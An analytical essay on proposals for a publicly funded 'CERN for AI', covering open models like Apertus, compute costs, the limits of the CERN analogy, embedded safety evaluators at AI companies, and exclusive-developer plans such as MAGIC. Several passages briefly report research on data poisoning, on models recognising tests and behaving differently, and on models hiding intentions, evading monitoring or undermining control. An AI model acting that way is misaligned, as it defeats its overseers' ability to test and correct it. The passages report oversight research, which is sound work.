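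More compute would still have helped with experiments before and during the main run. BLOOM's final training run caused about 37 per cent of the project's computing emissions, and the rest came from trial runs, tests and other work. The Apertus team tried a less precise number format that raised speed by about 26 per cent, but the model's errors soon jumped and the team had to return to the earlier format. A company with a larger computer could have run several such experiments at once. Compute also matters much more when these models are compared with the frontier models of 2026.

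Staff and time probably explain more of the weakness in mathematics and coding. Apertus had a core team of 17 and about 70 other contributors. Unlike most of its rivals in 2025, it had not yet used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. SmolLM3, a Hugging Face model with only 3 billion parameters, beat Apertus 70B on average in coding and mathematics, so the size of the Swiss computer is unlikely to explain the weakness. The public engineers also needed outside help with a faulty chip driver and other problems. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes support from staff at Nvidia and the computer maker HPE as "instrumental" to the project.

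The rules about data probably did less harm, at least by volume of text lost. The Swiss team excluded websites that had opted out of AI crawling by January 2025, and deleted their pages from collections going back to 2013. This removed about 8 per cent of the English tokens and 4 per cent of the multilingual ones. The loss of quality may be larger, because newspapers and other publishers of well-edited text have more reason to opt out than owners of spam sites. Using so much non-English text may also have lowered the English scores, but supporting other languages was part of the model's purpose.

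The team took other legal precautions, using only code with permissive licences and leaving out fine-tuning data whose terms were too restrictive. Excluding that data could make the model worse at following instructions, because many of the best examples for teaching this come from commercial models, whose owners limit their reuse. To keep the model from memorising passages, the researchers also used a training method called Goldfish, which skips about 2 per cent of the tokens when correcting the model. They found that this did little harm to performance.

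OLMo 2, which is also fully open, did better than Apertus 70B on both knowledge and mathematics with fewer than half as many parameters. This suggests that openness itself was not Apertus's main handicap.

### What do researchers gain from the data?

Researchers can study a model's inner workings with open weights alone. A cantonal office that wants to keep documents on its own computers also needs only open weights, so it could use Qwen instead of Apertus. Companies' open-weight models therefore offer many of the practical benefits that people attribute to public models.

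Open training data also lets researchers test how particular texts affect a model. The Apertus team planted passages from out-of-copyright books in the data, including some once and others up to 128 times, and then tested whether the model could recite them. The Goldfish training method strongly suppressed word-for-word recall, even of passages that appeared 128 times. The team published the passages so that others can repeat the test. It also planted artificial text to study data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with training data to change how a model behaves. Outsiders can't run controlled experiments like these on a finished model whose data is secret.

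If a model does well on a mathematics test, researchers with access to its training data can check whether the data included the questions. Authors can also check whether the developers respected an opt-out. Intermediate versions of the model let researchers see when during training it picked up a skill or a bias.

Even so, full openness does not guarantee clear documentation. The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. In *Apertus v1.5*, the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin gave the Swiss model's summary a C for transparency, partly because it mentions web crawlers without explaining how the team used them. The grade applies only to the summary. Determined researchers can inspect the scripts and data directly, though a citizen who wants a quick answer probably won't.

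### Do open models need a public laboratory?

The strongest open-weight models come from Chinese developers, most of them private companies. This weakens the argument that Europe needs a public laboratory to have open models. European projects also benefit from Chinese openness. Prelude was newly trained with EU money, but its architecture closely follows that of Qwen 3, a Chinese model.

A non-profit released OLMo and a company released SmolLM3, so full openness does not require a government laboratory. But far fewer developers publish their training data than their weights, and those that publish their data are not the leaders. Companies have good reasons to keep data secret, including competition and the risk of copyright lawsuits, but a public laboratory could be legally required to publish it.

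A public laboratory could also offer more continuity than a company, which can stop releasing its models whenever its strategy changes. Users would keep the weights they had already downloaded, but these would gradually go out of date. The Swiss team plans regular releases for years to come, with updates at least twice a year to take account of requests to delete personal data. But BigScience depended on one grant, and OpenEuroLLM is an EU-funded project rather than a permanent institution. Continuity would come from a long-term budget, which public ownership alone does not provide.

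A public laboratory would be accountable to elected governments, which could ask it to cover neglected languages or explain why it had withheld a model, and auditors could examine its spending. Nobody in Europe can make such demands of Alibaba. Accountability could also make a laboratory slower and more cautious, and some of the legal caution in Apertus may be an early example. That caution might be a good reason for a hospital or a court to choose the model.

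All of these projects had far smaller budgets than the large proposals ask for. Apertus used at most 4,096 accelerators, while LAION wanted 100,000 and the Centre for Future Generations proposed buying 400,000. At an assumed rental price of €3 an hour for each accelerator on Alps, the main Apertus run would have cost about €18 million, excluding salaries and failed experiments. The Centre's proposed laboratory would spend more than 500 times that amount every year.

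The evidence therefore shows that public institutions can train and maintain a useful open model for a modest sum. It doesn't show whether they could compete at the frontier with billions. A bigger budget would pay for more experiments and for specialists in reinforcement learning, which were two of the clearest shortages. But the Swiss had a large computer before they had enough time or people to use it fully, and governments that buy only chips, as the EU largely does in its gigafactory plan, could easily repeat the problem on a larger scale.

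## Where does the comparison with CERN hold, and where does it break?

Campaigners for a CERN for AI want governments to spend hundreds of times what public open models have cost so far. Much of their evidence that this would work is CERN's success, so the argument depends on whether the conditions that helped CERN also exist in AI, and some of them do.

| Condition at CERN | In AI | Does the comparison hold? |
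|---|---|---|
| Equipment costs more than a university, and most countries, would pay alone | Also true of frontier training | Yes |
| Europe was losing researchers to richer employers | Also true, but the employers are companies | As a diagnosis, less as a cure |
| Companies undersupply the knowledge | True of tests, datasets and safety research | Yes |
| No single state controls the governing body | Governments could copy this | For votes, not for chip supplies |
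| The main machine is indivisible | Only the largest training runs need one site | Partly |
| Equipment lasts for decades | Chips last about four years | No |
| No company competes | Companies outspend states and hold the best models | No |
| Results have little direct market or military value | Models have both | No |
| Physicists agree on questions that one machine can answer | Researchers disagree about goals and methods | Mostly not |

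### Cost, talent and public goods

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares CERN with the International Space Station and the experimental fusion reactor ITER. All three have high fixed costs that no university could meet. Computing for frontier models has similarly high fixed costs, so countries could share a large cluster and perhaps even the factories that make the next generation of chips.

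The Centre for Future Generations goes further and claims that the best chips are too expensive for any single European country or company. That is an exaggeration, since the chips in its own plan would cost €13 billion, which Germany could pay if it considered them important enough. But Germany could also pay for all of CERN, at about €1.5 billion a year, and has never wanted to. CERN's members share the cost because each gets access to the whole machine for a fraction of its price. A computing cluster can offer the same benefit if the members take turns using it or train a model together.

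Hoos and Irgens compare Europe's loss of AI researchers with its loss of physicists after the Second World War. The two losses look alike, but CERN had an easier job winning people back. A physicist who wanted high-energy collisions had very few places to go, and none was a company. An AI researcher can join a company that offers a higher salary and more compute. According to Juijn and colleagues, academics have moved to companies largely to test ideas at a scale that universities can't afford, and many companies advertise their compute when they recruit. A public laboratory would therefore need a large computer just to attract good applicants.

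Juijn and colleagues also write that CERN employs about 70 per cent of the world's leading particle physicists. The figure makes sense only if it includes CERN's visiting users. In AI, a visitor who has spent two years learning to train large models might well join a company instead of returning to a university.

An AI laboratory would need computing experts, whose skills companies also want, and even physics has trouble keeping them. The *Physics Briefing Book* (2025), which informed the 2026 update of Europe's particle physics strategy, warns that universities and research institutes show little commitment to long-term careers for these experts. It rates this lack of commitment as a bigger long-term worry than any trend in technology.

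The comparison holds best for public goods. Companies have little reason to pay for knowledge that their competitors can use for free. Governments paid for the search for the Higgs boson because nobody could sell the discovery. In AI, Chatham House says companies might undersupply robustness tests, auditing tools and datasets for detecting harmful bias. The Centre for Future Generations puts safety at only about 2 per cent of the AI industry's research spending, compared with 50–90 per cent in other industries. The higher range is hard to believe for industry as a whole, though it might fit a field such as nuclear power. The public-goods argument supports a fairly cheap laboratory, because writing good tests requires skilled people and access to models, not 400,000 accelerators.

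Governments could also copy CERN's Council, in which no single state has control. Chatham House argues that CERN's treaty and its direct funding from governments give it protection from political pressure that even national laboratories cannot have. But a government that controls exports of chips or chip-making equipment could still cut off an AI laboratory's supply of computers, even if it had only one vote in the council or none. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) points out that a small number of countries dominate cloud computing and the chip supply chain. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands had already restricted sales of AI chips or chip-making equipment to China.

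Bringing rival powers together would also be harder for AI. Most of the leading AI developers are in the United States and China. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* describes CERN as a collaboration that includes geopolitical rivals, but CERN has been a weaker example since it ended its cooperation with Russia. According to Chatham House, founding an international body is also arguably harder now than it was just after the Second World War.

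### Can a laboratory divide its compute?

A data centre with half its planned computers is still useful, whereas a collider works only as a whole. Half of the LHC's ring would produce no collisions, and the United States got no particle physics from the collider tunnel it abandoned in Texas.

This difference partly favours AI. Chatham House says that more than 10,000 scientists and engineers helped design and build the LHC over a decade, and suggests that an AI laboratory could grow much faster because its servers are modular. The laboratory could open with a few thousand chips, rent more as needed, and stop expanding if the results were disappointing.

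It also weakens the case for a single site, even for a laboratory that trains large models. If Juijn and colleagues' laboratory split its superchips among five campuses, each would have 40,000, enough to train a model on the scale of those the leading companies were developing in 2024.

Sharing a collider is also different from sharing AI chips. The LHC's beams collide inside several detectors, so several experiments collect data at once, and thousands of physicists can analyse the same collisions. But a chip running one researcher's job can't run another's at the same time. If a laboratory only lends out its chips, it will have a waiting list, and each new user will make the wait longer.

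A large trained model with open weights is the closest thing in AI to a year of LHC data, because any number of people can study it without interfering with one another. Governments that want CERN's kind of sharing should therefore use some of their compute to train a few large shared models, as LAION proposed, instead of dividing all of it among applicants.

### Buying the chips again

CERN's machines last for decades. The LHC started up in 2008, and the current upgrade should keep it useful well into the 2030s. Its protons still pass through the Proton Synchrotron, a smaller machine that CERN switched on in 1959.

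The Centre for Future Generations assumes that AI chips last four years on average. Its proposed laboratory would have €24.5 billion of data centre equipment, or roughly €25 billion. If the laboratory replaced all of it every four years, the cost would be

€25 billion ÷ 4 = €6.25 billion a year,

or about four times CERN's entire annual budget.

This overstates the bill, because buildings outlast chips. About €18 billion of the total is for chips and the connections between them, and the other €6.5 billion is for buildings, cooling and power equipment. If the buildings and their equipment last 20 years, the cost falls to

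€18 billion ÷ 4 + €6.5 billion ÷ 20 ≈ €4.8 billion a year.

Juijn and colleagues estimate that a CERN for AI would cost roughly €7.2 billion a year, including about €2.3 billion for staff, energy and other running costs. Even without those running costs, the remaining €4.9 billion or so is more than three times CERN's budget.

The 20 years is only an assumption. Newer chips may need stronger cooling, so the laboratory might have to refit its buildings sooner, but cutting their life to ten years would add only about €0.3 billion a year. The life of the chips matters much more:

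| Life of the chips | Chips and connections (€ billion a year) | Buildings, cooling and power (€ billion a year) | Total (€ billion a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 6.0 | 0.3 | 6.3 |
| 4 years | 4.5 | 0.3 | 4.8 |
| 6 years | 3.0 | 0.3 | 3.3 |

Even if the chips lasted six years, the equipment alone would cost about twice as much as CERN.

Most chips would still work after four years. The main reason to replace them would be that newer ones do more calculations with the same electricity, so when to replace them depends on the laboratory's purpose. If it is meant to keep up with the largest companies, it has to keep buying new chips, and another €18 billion may not be enough if the companies have increased their own spending.

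A laboratory that stayed a few years behind the leading developers would spend far less. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the compute cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. If that trend continued, a level that costs €1 billion to reach today would cost about €10 million in four years.

CERN has a milder version of this problem, because it also needs ordinary computers. According to the *Physics Briefing Book*, computing for particle physics has to stay "on the top of the technology curve", which takes continuous research. But computing is a supporting cost for CERN, while computers would be most of an AI laboratory's equipment. The chips and connections would cost €18 billion, more than the €16 billion Future Circular Collider, which Germany's research ministry has already balked at. Governments would also have to buy the chips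 and connections again every few years.

### Competing with companies

No company has built a rival to the LHC, because it would have nothing to sell, but companies are building AI data centres. Juijn and colleagues reported in 2024 that Microsoft was spending $19 billion a quarter on them. The European Commission had just announced €800 million for AI infrastructure over three years, about as much as Microsoft spent every four days. Both the EU's plans and the companies' spending have grown since then.

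The companies also hold the best models, which now help to build the next ones. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, studied this at Anthropic in October 2026. *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), a letter from Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, summarises the findings. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at "around twice the rate" of March 2024 to October 2025. It estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that using AI in research explained most of the acceleration.

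A public AI laboratory with weaker models than a company's could fall further behind even if it had just as many chips, because the company could use its better models to speed up its research. CERN has never faced this problem, since owning the LHC doesn't double the speed at which it can design a better collider.

Nuclear physics had enormous military and commercial value in 1953, so CERN's founders left out reactors and bombs and kept to a part of the field that had much less. CERN has still produced useful things, most famously the World Wide Web, but as by-products of its research. A general-purpose AI model is useful in itself, so members of a shared laboratory that built one would have more reason than CERN's members to quarrel over the results.

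An AI laboratory could follow CERN's founders' example and choose a less valuable part of its field. This is one of the better arguments for limiting it to safety research.

### Does a laboratory need an agreed question?

Physicists designed the LHC largely to find out whether the Higgs boson existed, but AI researchers have no comparable question that one machine could settle. *Building Big Science from the Bottom-Up*, an essay on organising AI safety research, observes that the field lacks both a central facility like CERN and a single goal like sequencing the human genome. It favours building up from the work of existing groups over imposing a large project from above.

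Europe has already had trouble with a big project whose scientists disagreed about its direction. Stix lists the Human Brain Project, one of the EU's flagship research programmes, alongside CERN as a possible inspiration for European AI. But in 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists threatened in an open letter to boycott the project, partly because they considered its approach too narrow.

CERN's history suggests that the lack of an agreed question is a less serious problem than it looks. Physicists first proposed the Higgs boson in 1964, ten years after the Convention came into force. The founders agreed to build powerful machines, and physicists worked out together what to do with them. They still set priorities jointly, through the European strategy that the *Physics Briefing Book* was written to inform. An AI laboratory could set its priorities the same way without a single question, although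 governments would find it harder to tell whether the laboratory had succeeded.

### Elliot Jones's worries about a safety centre

In a 2024 analysis for Chatham House, Elliot Jones considers an international centre to study AI safety. The centre probably wouldn't control the most capable AI systems itself, so he expects it to depend on companies for access to their models, training data and engineering knowledge. Aerospace companies must share safety information by law, but the leading AI developers had only promised to give selected researchers access, and Jones doubted that such promises would mean much without regulation.

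Jones hopes that an international centre could negotiate better access to companies' models. This seems plausible if the EU backs the centre, since the companies want to sell there. Companies might still object that a centre able to copy a model could leak it. He replies that some research, such as interpretability, may not need the latest models.

He also worries about distance, because the best safety research may happen next to the teams that develop frontier models, where researchers can see how a system is made. A scientist in Geneva is unlikely to hear about a strange result that appears halfway through a training run in San Francisco. But a safety researcher employed by the developer may find it hard to publish something that embarrasses the company. Having people in both places would be useful, but experienced safety researchers are scarce.

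Even when companies publish their findings, others can act on them only after a delay. METR's result makes this delay more serious, because if a company improves its models twice as fast as before, a finding that reaches the centre after six months is about as out of date as one that used to take a year. Jones adds that some researchers won't want to work somewhere that is always behind, so the centre would need to offer incentives competitive with industry's.

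Finally, he worries that the companies might gain too much influence over the centre (*capture*). He thinks CERN's structure would help, because its many member countries and range of disciplines make it hard for one interest to dominate.

This reply is only partly convincing. CERN's voting rules keep one state from controlling the others, but a company's influence would come through donations, future jobs and access to models. CAIRNE's rule that only governments may fund the laboratory would exclude company donations, while the Centre for Future Generations would give up that protection in return for private investment. Neither approach deals with access, and a company might delay or ignore a centre's requests after the centre published an embarrassing report about it.

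Jones also doubts how much a technical centre could achieve, because safety depends partly on values and some harms appear only when people use a model for a particular purpose. He suggests asking a representative sample of humanity what "safety" should cover. He also accepts that a CERN for AI might prove "too expensive, too cumbersome, or simply unnecessary".

### The AI Safety Project

A laboratory that trained its own frontier models would depend less on companies, but it would have to pay the €7.2 billion annual bill. In 2023 Ho and colleagues, who included researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, outlined the AI Safety Project, a laboratory modelled on CERN and ITER that would do only safety research.

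The project would bring together leading experts, engineers and a large amount of compute, and would get access to advanced models through agreements with their developers. Its researchers would look for ways to make AI systems more reliable and harder to misuse. Unlike CERN, it would not have to be an intergovernmental body. Ho and colleagues expected governments such as those of the United States and the United Kingdom to start it with AI companies and civil society groups, and other countries to join later. The project would publish its safety findings, but its members could jointly own commercially valuable inventions or license them cheaply.

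This would solve much of the money problem. The proposal gives no figure for compute, but a project with 10,000 accelerators would have more than twice as many as the Swiss team used for Apertus, and one fortieth of the 400,000 in the Centre for Future Generations' plan. On the same assumptions about prices and lifetimes, the equipment would cost about €120 million a year, less than a tenth of CERN's budget.

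The project would also have less reason to compete with companies, because it wouldn't need to sell a better model, but its results could still be commercially valuable. Training models on human feedback, for example, grew partly out of safety research and helped turn language models into popular chatbots. A method for finding a model's weaknesses could help attackers as well as developers.

But giving up frontier development makes the access problem worse. Physicists at CERN study collisions that CERN produces, while researchers at the AI Safety Project would often be studying other organisations' models, whose owners could refuse access. Ho and colleagues thought adequate access might be difficult to negotiate, because a researcher with close access to a model may be able to copy its weights or work out how to reproduce it.

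They suggested that the project could reduce the risk by restricting its membership, keeping sensitive information in separate compartments and giving each researcher only the access that a study requires. Someone designing tests can often use the same kind of online interface as customers. Interpretability researchers need the weights, but an older, less sensitive model may be enough.

These are sensible measures, and the growth of open-weight models has made the last one easier. But researchers can't learn by studying an open-weight model whether a company's newest internal model hides its intentions or has started to evade monitoring. Limited access is therefore least useful for this question, which may be the one governments most urgently want answered, and most useful for general research.

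Ho and colleagues also worried that the project would take safety researchers away from the companies building frontier models, and suggested giving those researchers dual appointments or advisory roles. This would reduce the distance that worries Jones but make capture more likely, because the same person would work for the laboratory and for a company it studied. Ho and colleagues left open whether their project would be the best way to make AI safer.

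### Evaluators inside the companies

Since then, a few non-profits and research companies have gained some of the access that the AI Safety Project would need, without governments founding a laboratory. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, this included the models' raw chains of thought, the text they produce while working through a problem. METR stated that the companies had not removed anything important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the report.

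Some evaluators thought they needed more than access to models. In September 2026, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* argued that outsiders usually tested a model just before its public release, but some recent incidents had begun much earlier in development. A company may use a dangerous model internally for months before releasing it. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every internal use, and a test of the finished model can't reveal those. Models also sometimes recognise a test and behave differently. Apollo therefore wanted evaluators to work inside companies with the same access as employees.

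Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". It compared the arrangement to having bank examiners on site. Anthropic could not veto METR's reports but could require narrow redactions.

Those redactions substantially affected METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which appeared three weeks later. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR had the right to disclose the removals, and it described what it could of the missing evidence. It also warned that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, which is a good reason to want other experts to see it.

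A British parliamentary committee then asked Anthropic about the redactions. White replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the full report or the omitted information. She accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing. At CERN, by contrast, outside physicists can eventually reanalyse much of the data behind a result.

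OpenAI gives outside evaluators narrower access. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them employee-level access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope of work. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an agreement under which six evaluators will spend four months inside OpenAI. They will investigate whether models try to undermine attempts to control them or their successors, both during training and when OpenAI's staff use them. Under the agreement, Apollo may publicly explain the limits on its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of whether OpenAI's own tests catch behaviour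 such as deception and manipulation.

MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed, but welcomed the choice of evaluators and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them.

These agreements are voluntary, which is also their main weakness. Before the October announcement, Gyges (2026) objected in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR had too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. He also doubted its independence. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an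 audit.

A publicly funded laboratory could help with some of this by hiring more evaluators, offering them secure careers and setting strict rules on conflicts of interest. It could also send its researchers to work where the models are, whereas CERN usually brings them to a central site. That would address much of Jones's worry about distance, and a team that spent time at several companies could compare their methods.

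The laboratory would still need a company's permission to enter. A founding treaty would bind its member governments, but it would not by itself oblige a company in California to admit researchers or let them publish their findings. Governments with authority over the company would have to require both by law, and a regulator would have to enforce the requirement. The laboratory could then do the research without the company's goodwill.

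## Why do some proposals name CERN but describe an exclusive developer?

A few plans would have governments ban everyone except a single international body from developing advanced AI. This goes much further than a law giving public researchers access to AI companies, which would still leave those companies free to build what they liked. Writers on AI policy often call these plans "CERN for AI", although CERN's Convention gives it no right to stop others from doing the same research.

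### What MAGIC would do

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) is one of the clearest examples. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, often described as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI.

Hausenloy and colleagues start from the problem that a model may become dangerous during training. Testing the finished model would then come too late, so somebody has to watch each large training run and be able to stop it. They conclude that all such runs must take place in one facility. That conclusion needs more support, since inspectors with the power to stop a run could do the same job at several sites.

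The ban would cover every outside training run above a compute threshold, which Hausenloy and colleagues suggest setting at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Member governments would order cloud companies, which already track the size of training runs, to block anything larger. They would also check each other's enforcement. Developers can buy their own chips, so in the long run members would need a directory of advanced chips, and export controls against countries that stayed out or broke the rules. Hausenloy and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 100 organisations, and probably about 30, could gather enough chips to train a state-of-the-art model.

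Inside the facility, researchers would begin with models at the level of GPT-4 and look for designs that are easier to understand and have clear limits. They would move on to more capable models only after proving the earlier ones safe. If they couldn't, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough.

Security would be extremely tight. MAGIC's systems would have no connection to the internet, and its scientists would work in separate compartments and undergo background checks and "lifestyle monitoring". They could go to prison for revealing secrets, and a non-compete clause would bar them from similar projects after they left. MAGIC would vet its research before sharing it with anyone else, including researchers from its own member countries.

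In return, members would share the benefits. Hausenloy and colleagues expect scientific advances like AlphaFold at first, then large economic gains if MAGIC later builds safe general-purpose systems. Any country could join the ban, but only selected experts would see the most advanced research.

| | CERN | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|
| Outside researchers | Run experiments on the machines | Mostly kept out, though some versions would lend them monitored compute |
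| Results | CERN must publish them or make them generally available | Secret until MAGIC has vetted them |
| Departing scientists | Take home what they have learned | Bound by secrecy and non-compete clauses |
| Rivals | Free to build the same machine | Illegal above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP |
| Control | One vote for each member state | Not specified |

Hausenloy and colleagues set aside whether governments would agree to the plan and present MAGIC as one possible answer among several. They also concede that concentrating safety research in one place could slow it down, and suggest that a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories might work instead. The lack of voting rules is a more serious gap, because whoever controlled MAGIC would control the only advanced AI in the world.

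### CERN in the footnotes

The MAGIC paper mentions CERN only in two footnotes and a reference. The first footnote describes CERN and the fusion project ITER as collaborations that control a technology through "the physical concentration of resources", and adds that CERN "retains exclusive access" to its facilities, including the LHC.

Most of the people who use CERN's machines work for other institutions, so its access rules are not exclusive. CERN does decide who may run an experiment in its tunnel, as any laboratory does.

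CERN's *LHCb releases first set of data to the public* is an odd source for the claim, because it announces that anyone can download 200 terabytes of data from LHCb, one of the LHC's main experiments. This was a fifth of what LHCb had recorded in 2011 and 2012. The notice links the release to the values of openness in CERN's Convention. LHCb released the rest in December 2023, according to CERN's *LHCb releases the entire Run I dataset* (2023), which puts the total at about 800 terabytes.

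One remark in the first notice does support part of the footnote. Sebastian Neubert, who led LHCb's open data project, pointed out that no other experiment covers the same region. But he drew the opposite conclusion from this physical concentration, saying that the data belonged to society because they were unique and the public had paid for them.

Hausenloy and colleagues cite CERN in a footnote to a sentence about recruitment, where they expect MAGIC to attract talented people partly through its "exclusive resource access". The comparison is reasonable, since physicists go to Geneva for a machine they can't find elsewhere. In the next sentence, however, they use "this exclusivity" in a different sense, to mean that all advanced AI development outside MAGIC is illegal. CERN is a precedent for having the best equipment, but not for being the only body allowed to have it.

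The second footnote contains an unsourced claim that CERN scientists who work with classified information need "SECRET-level clearance". The claim fits poorly with the Convention's rules on military work and publication, which leave CERN's scientists very little to classify. Member states may keep their own security secrets, so someone at CERN may well hold a clearance from a national government, but that would be a weak precedent for a laboratory that keeps its main results secret.

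Hausenloy and colleagues don't depend on either footnote. Their main precedents are the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and the TRIPS agreement on intellectual property, which they credit with giving poorer countries access to medicines. These fit MAGIC's ban, secrecy and shared benefits much better than CERN does, although the Manhattan Project is a weak example of keeping a secret because Soviet spies worked inside it.

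### Which plans really invoke CERN?

Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, made the comparison directly in an April 2023 Financial Times essay about what he called the race to God-like AI. Shortly afterwards, he became chair of the British government's AI taskforce. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) summarises his concern that companies knew the systems they were developing could be highly dangerous but could not stop racing.

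Hogarth proposed an "island", a highly secure and isolated facility where experts would try to build such systems. All other attempts would be illegal, and nothing could leave the island for commercial use until it was provably safe. He cited CERN as a precedent for taking the profit motive out of potentially dangerous research by giving it to an intergovernmental organisation. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute later described his idea as an AI project modelled on CERN, without mentioning the ban.

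CERN is a public body without a profit motive, but its founders didn't have to take particle physics away from any company, so we can't learn from its history what would happen if governments ordered some of the world's richest companies to stop their main line of business.

Most other plans for an exclusive developer draw on the Baruch Plan, which the United States proposed in 1946. It would have given an international Atomic Development Authority a monopoly over dangerous nuclear activities. The plan grew out of an American study, the Acheson–Lilienthal report, and failed because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on it. CERN is almost the opposite precedent. Its founders signed their Convention in 1953 and kept to a part of nuclear physics that nobody thought it necessary to monopolise.

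The Institute for Law & AI's *International AI Institutions*, a review of 49 proposals, clearly separates joint research from an international monopoly. Its models for joint research are CERN, ITER, the International Space Station and the Human Genome Project, and its models for a monopoly are the 1946 plans. The researcher Daniel Dewey, for example, suggested a joint AI project with a monopoly over hazardous development "in the same spirit" as the Baruch Plan, and admitted that it might be politically impossible. But the distinction is evidently easy to lose, since the same review, after describing Dewey's plan and MAGIC, refers to the proposals so far as ones for an institution "analogous to CERN".

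Ho and colleagues use the CERN comparison more carefully. CERN is their model for an AI Safety Project that would not restrict other developers. They also discuss a separate body that might hold powerful AI on behalf of many countries. Their models for that body are the Atomic Development Authority and a nuclear fuel bank run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). They cite Hogarth's essay when discussing this second body, although Hogarth himself named CERN.

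*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) groups the Baruch Plan with *A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan by Andrea Miotti (one of MAGIC's inventors) and three others. It lists *A Narrow Path* among proposals to concentrate advanced AI research in an international monopoly. The same list includes a "CERN for AI" that the policy researcher Miles Brundage sketched in December 2024. For comparison, it also cites Elliot Jones's analysis for Chatham House, which considers a safety centre that might build no AI at all.

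More recent plans tend to use models other than CERN. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty against AI far more capable than people. It borrows many of its mechanisms from American nuclear security, including the law on "Restricted Data", which can make information secret even when a private researcher discovers it by accident. The treaty would postpone superintelligence for everyone, potentially for decades, so it would not create an exclusive developer.

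Forethought, a research organisation, published a series in January 2026 on an international project to build AGI. Forethought prefers a project run by a coalition of democratic governments under temporary rules, with major benefits for countries outside the coalition. Its preferred model is Intelsat, the international consortium that built the first worldwide network of communications satellites. Rose Hadshar, one of its researchers, discusses this model as a way of treating AGI as commercial infrastructure "rather than a weapon or science project", which rules out both the Manhattan Project and CERN as models.

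William MacAskill, who wrote much of the series, sets out the arguments for and against such a project in *My favourite version of an international AGI project* (2026). In Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, he criticizes earlier plans, including his own, for overlooking the value of speeding up helpful kinds of AI. He describes both notes as unfinished work that he doesn't plan to pursue.

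| Plan | Main model | Who could build advanced AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Dewey's joint project | Baruch Plan | The project, where development is hazardous |
| Hogarth's island (2023) | CERN | The island |
| MAGIC (2023) | Montreal Protocol, Manhattan Project, TRIPS | MAGIC |
| AI Safety Project (2023) | CERN and ITER | Anyone |
| *A Narrow Path* (2024) | Baruch Plan, in Rendall and colleagues' classification | An international monopoly |
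| Draft agreement on superintelligence (2025) | American nuclear security | Nobody, in the case of superintelligence |
| Forethought's project (2026) | Intelsat | Preferably a coalition of democracies |

Hogarth's is the only exclusive developer in the table that takes CERN as its main model. In the other cases, the name comes mostly from people summarising the plans.

### Three kinds of "CERN for AI"

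*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* shows how far the label can stretch. Sastry and colleagues, who wrote it, apply "CERN for AI" to any international scientific megaproject focused on AI, and cite both Hogarth's essay and MAGIC as examples. Such a project could simply lend compute to researchers, but they also describe three more specific kinds:

| Kind | Purpose | A proposal that fits |
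|---|---|---|
| CERN for Frontier AI | Train frontier models safely and share the benefits widely | LAION's facility, or MAGIC |
| CERN for AI for Good | Use AI for public goods such as clean energy and medicine | EDIRAS, the European science advisers' institute |
| CERN for AI Safety | Learn to understand and control AI systems | Ho and colleagues' AI Safety Project |

This classification groups laboratories by what they would work on, regardless of what they could forbid. It therefore puts LAION's facility and MAGIC in the same row, although anyone could download LAION's models and almost nobody could see MAGIC's.

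Sastry and colleagues mention some arrangements in between. A CERN for Frontier AI could sell access to a model without releasing it, or transfer the weights to licensed companies and agencies in each member country. It might publish the weights later, once better models had made the old one less risky. None of these requires a ban on other developers.

Because the paper mixes different designs, its strongest warning is hard to judge. Sastry and colleagues write that a CERN for AI could be "one of the most radical expansions of the power of international organizations" in history, and that an oppressive government might monopolise the technology. These concerns are serious for MAGIC but hardly apply to an institute that lends chips to climate scientists.

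### One "CERN" would outlaw the other

A short calculation shows how badly two plans with the same label can conflict. LAION's petition asked for at least 100,000 accelerators. Suppose each can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and runs at 40 per cent of full speed, as in the earlier training example. Together they perform

10<sup>5</sup> × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 = 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP a second,

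and they reach MAGIC's limit after

10<sup>24</sup> ÷ (4 × 10<sup>19</sup>) = 25,000 seconds, or about seven hours.

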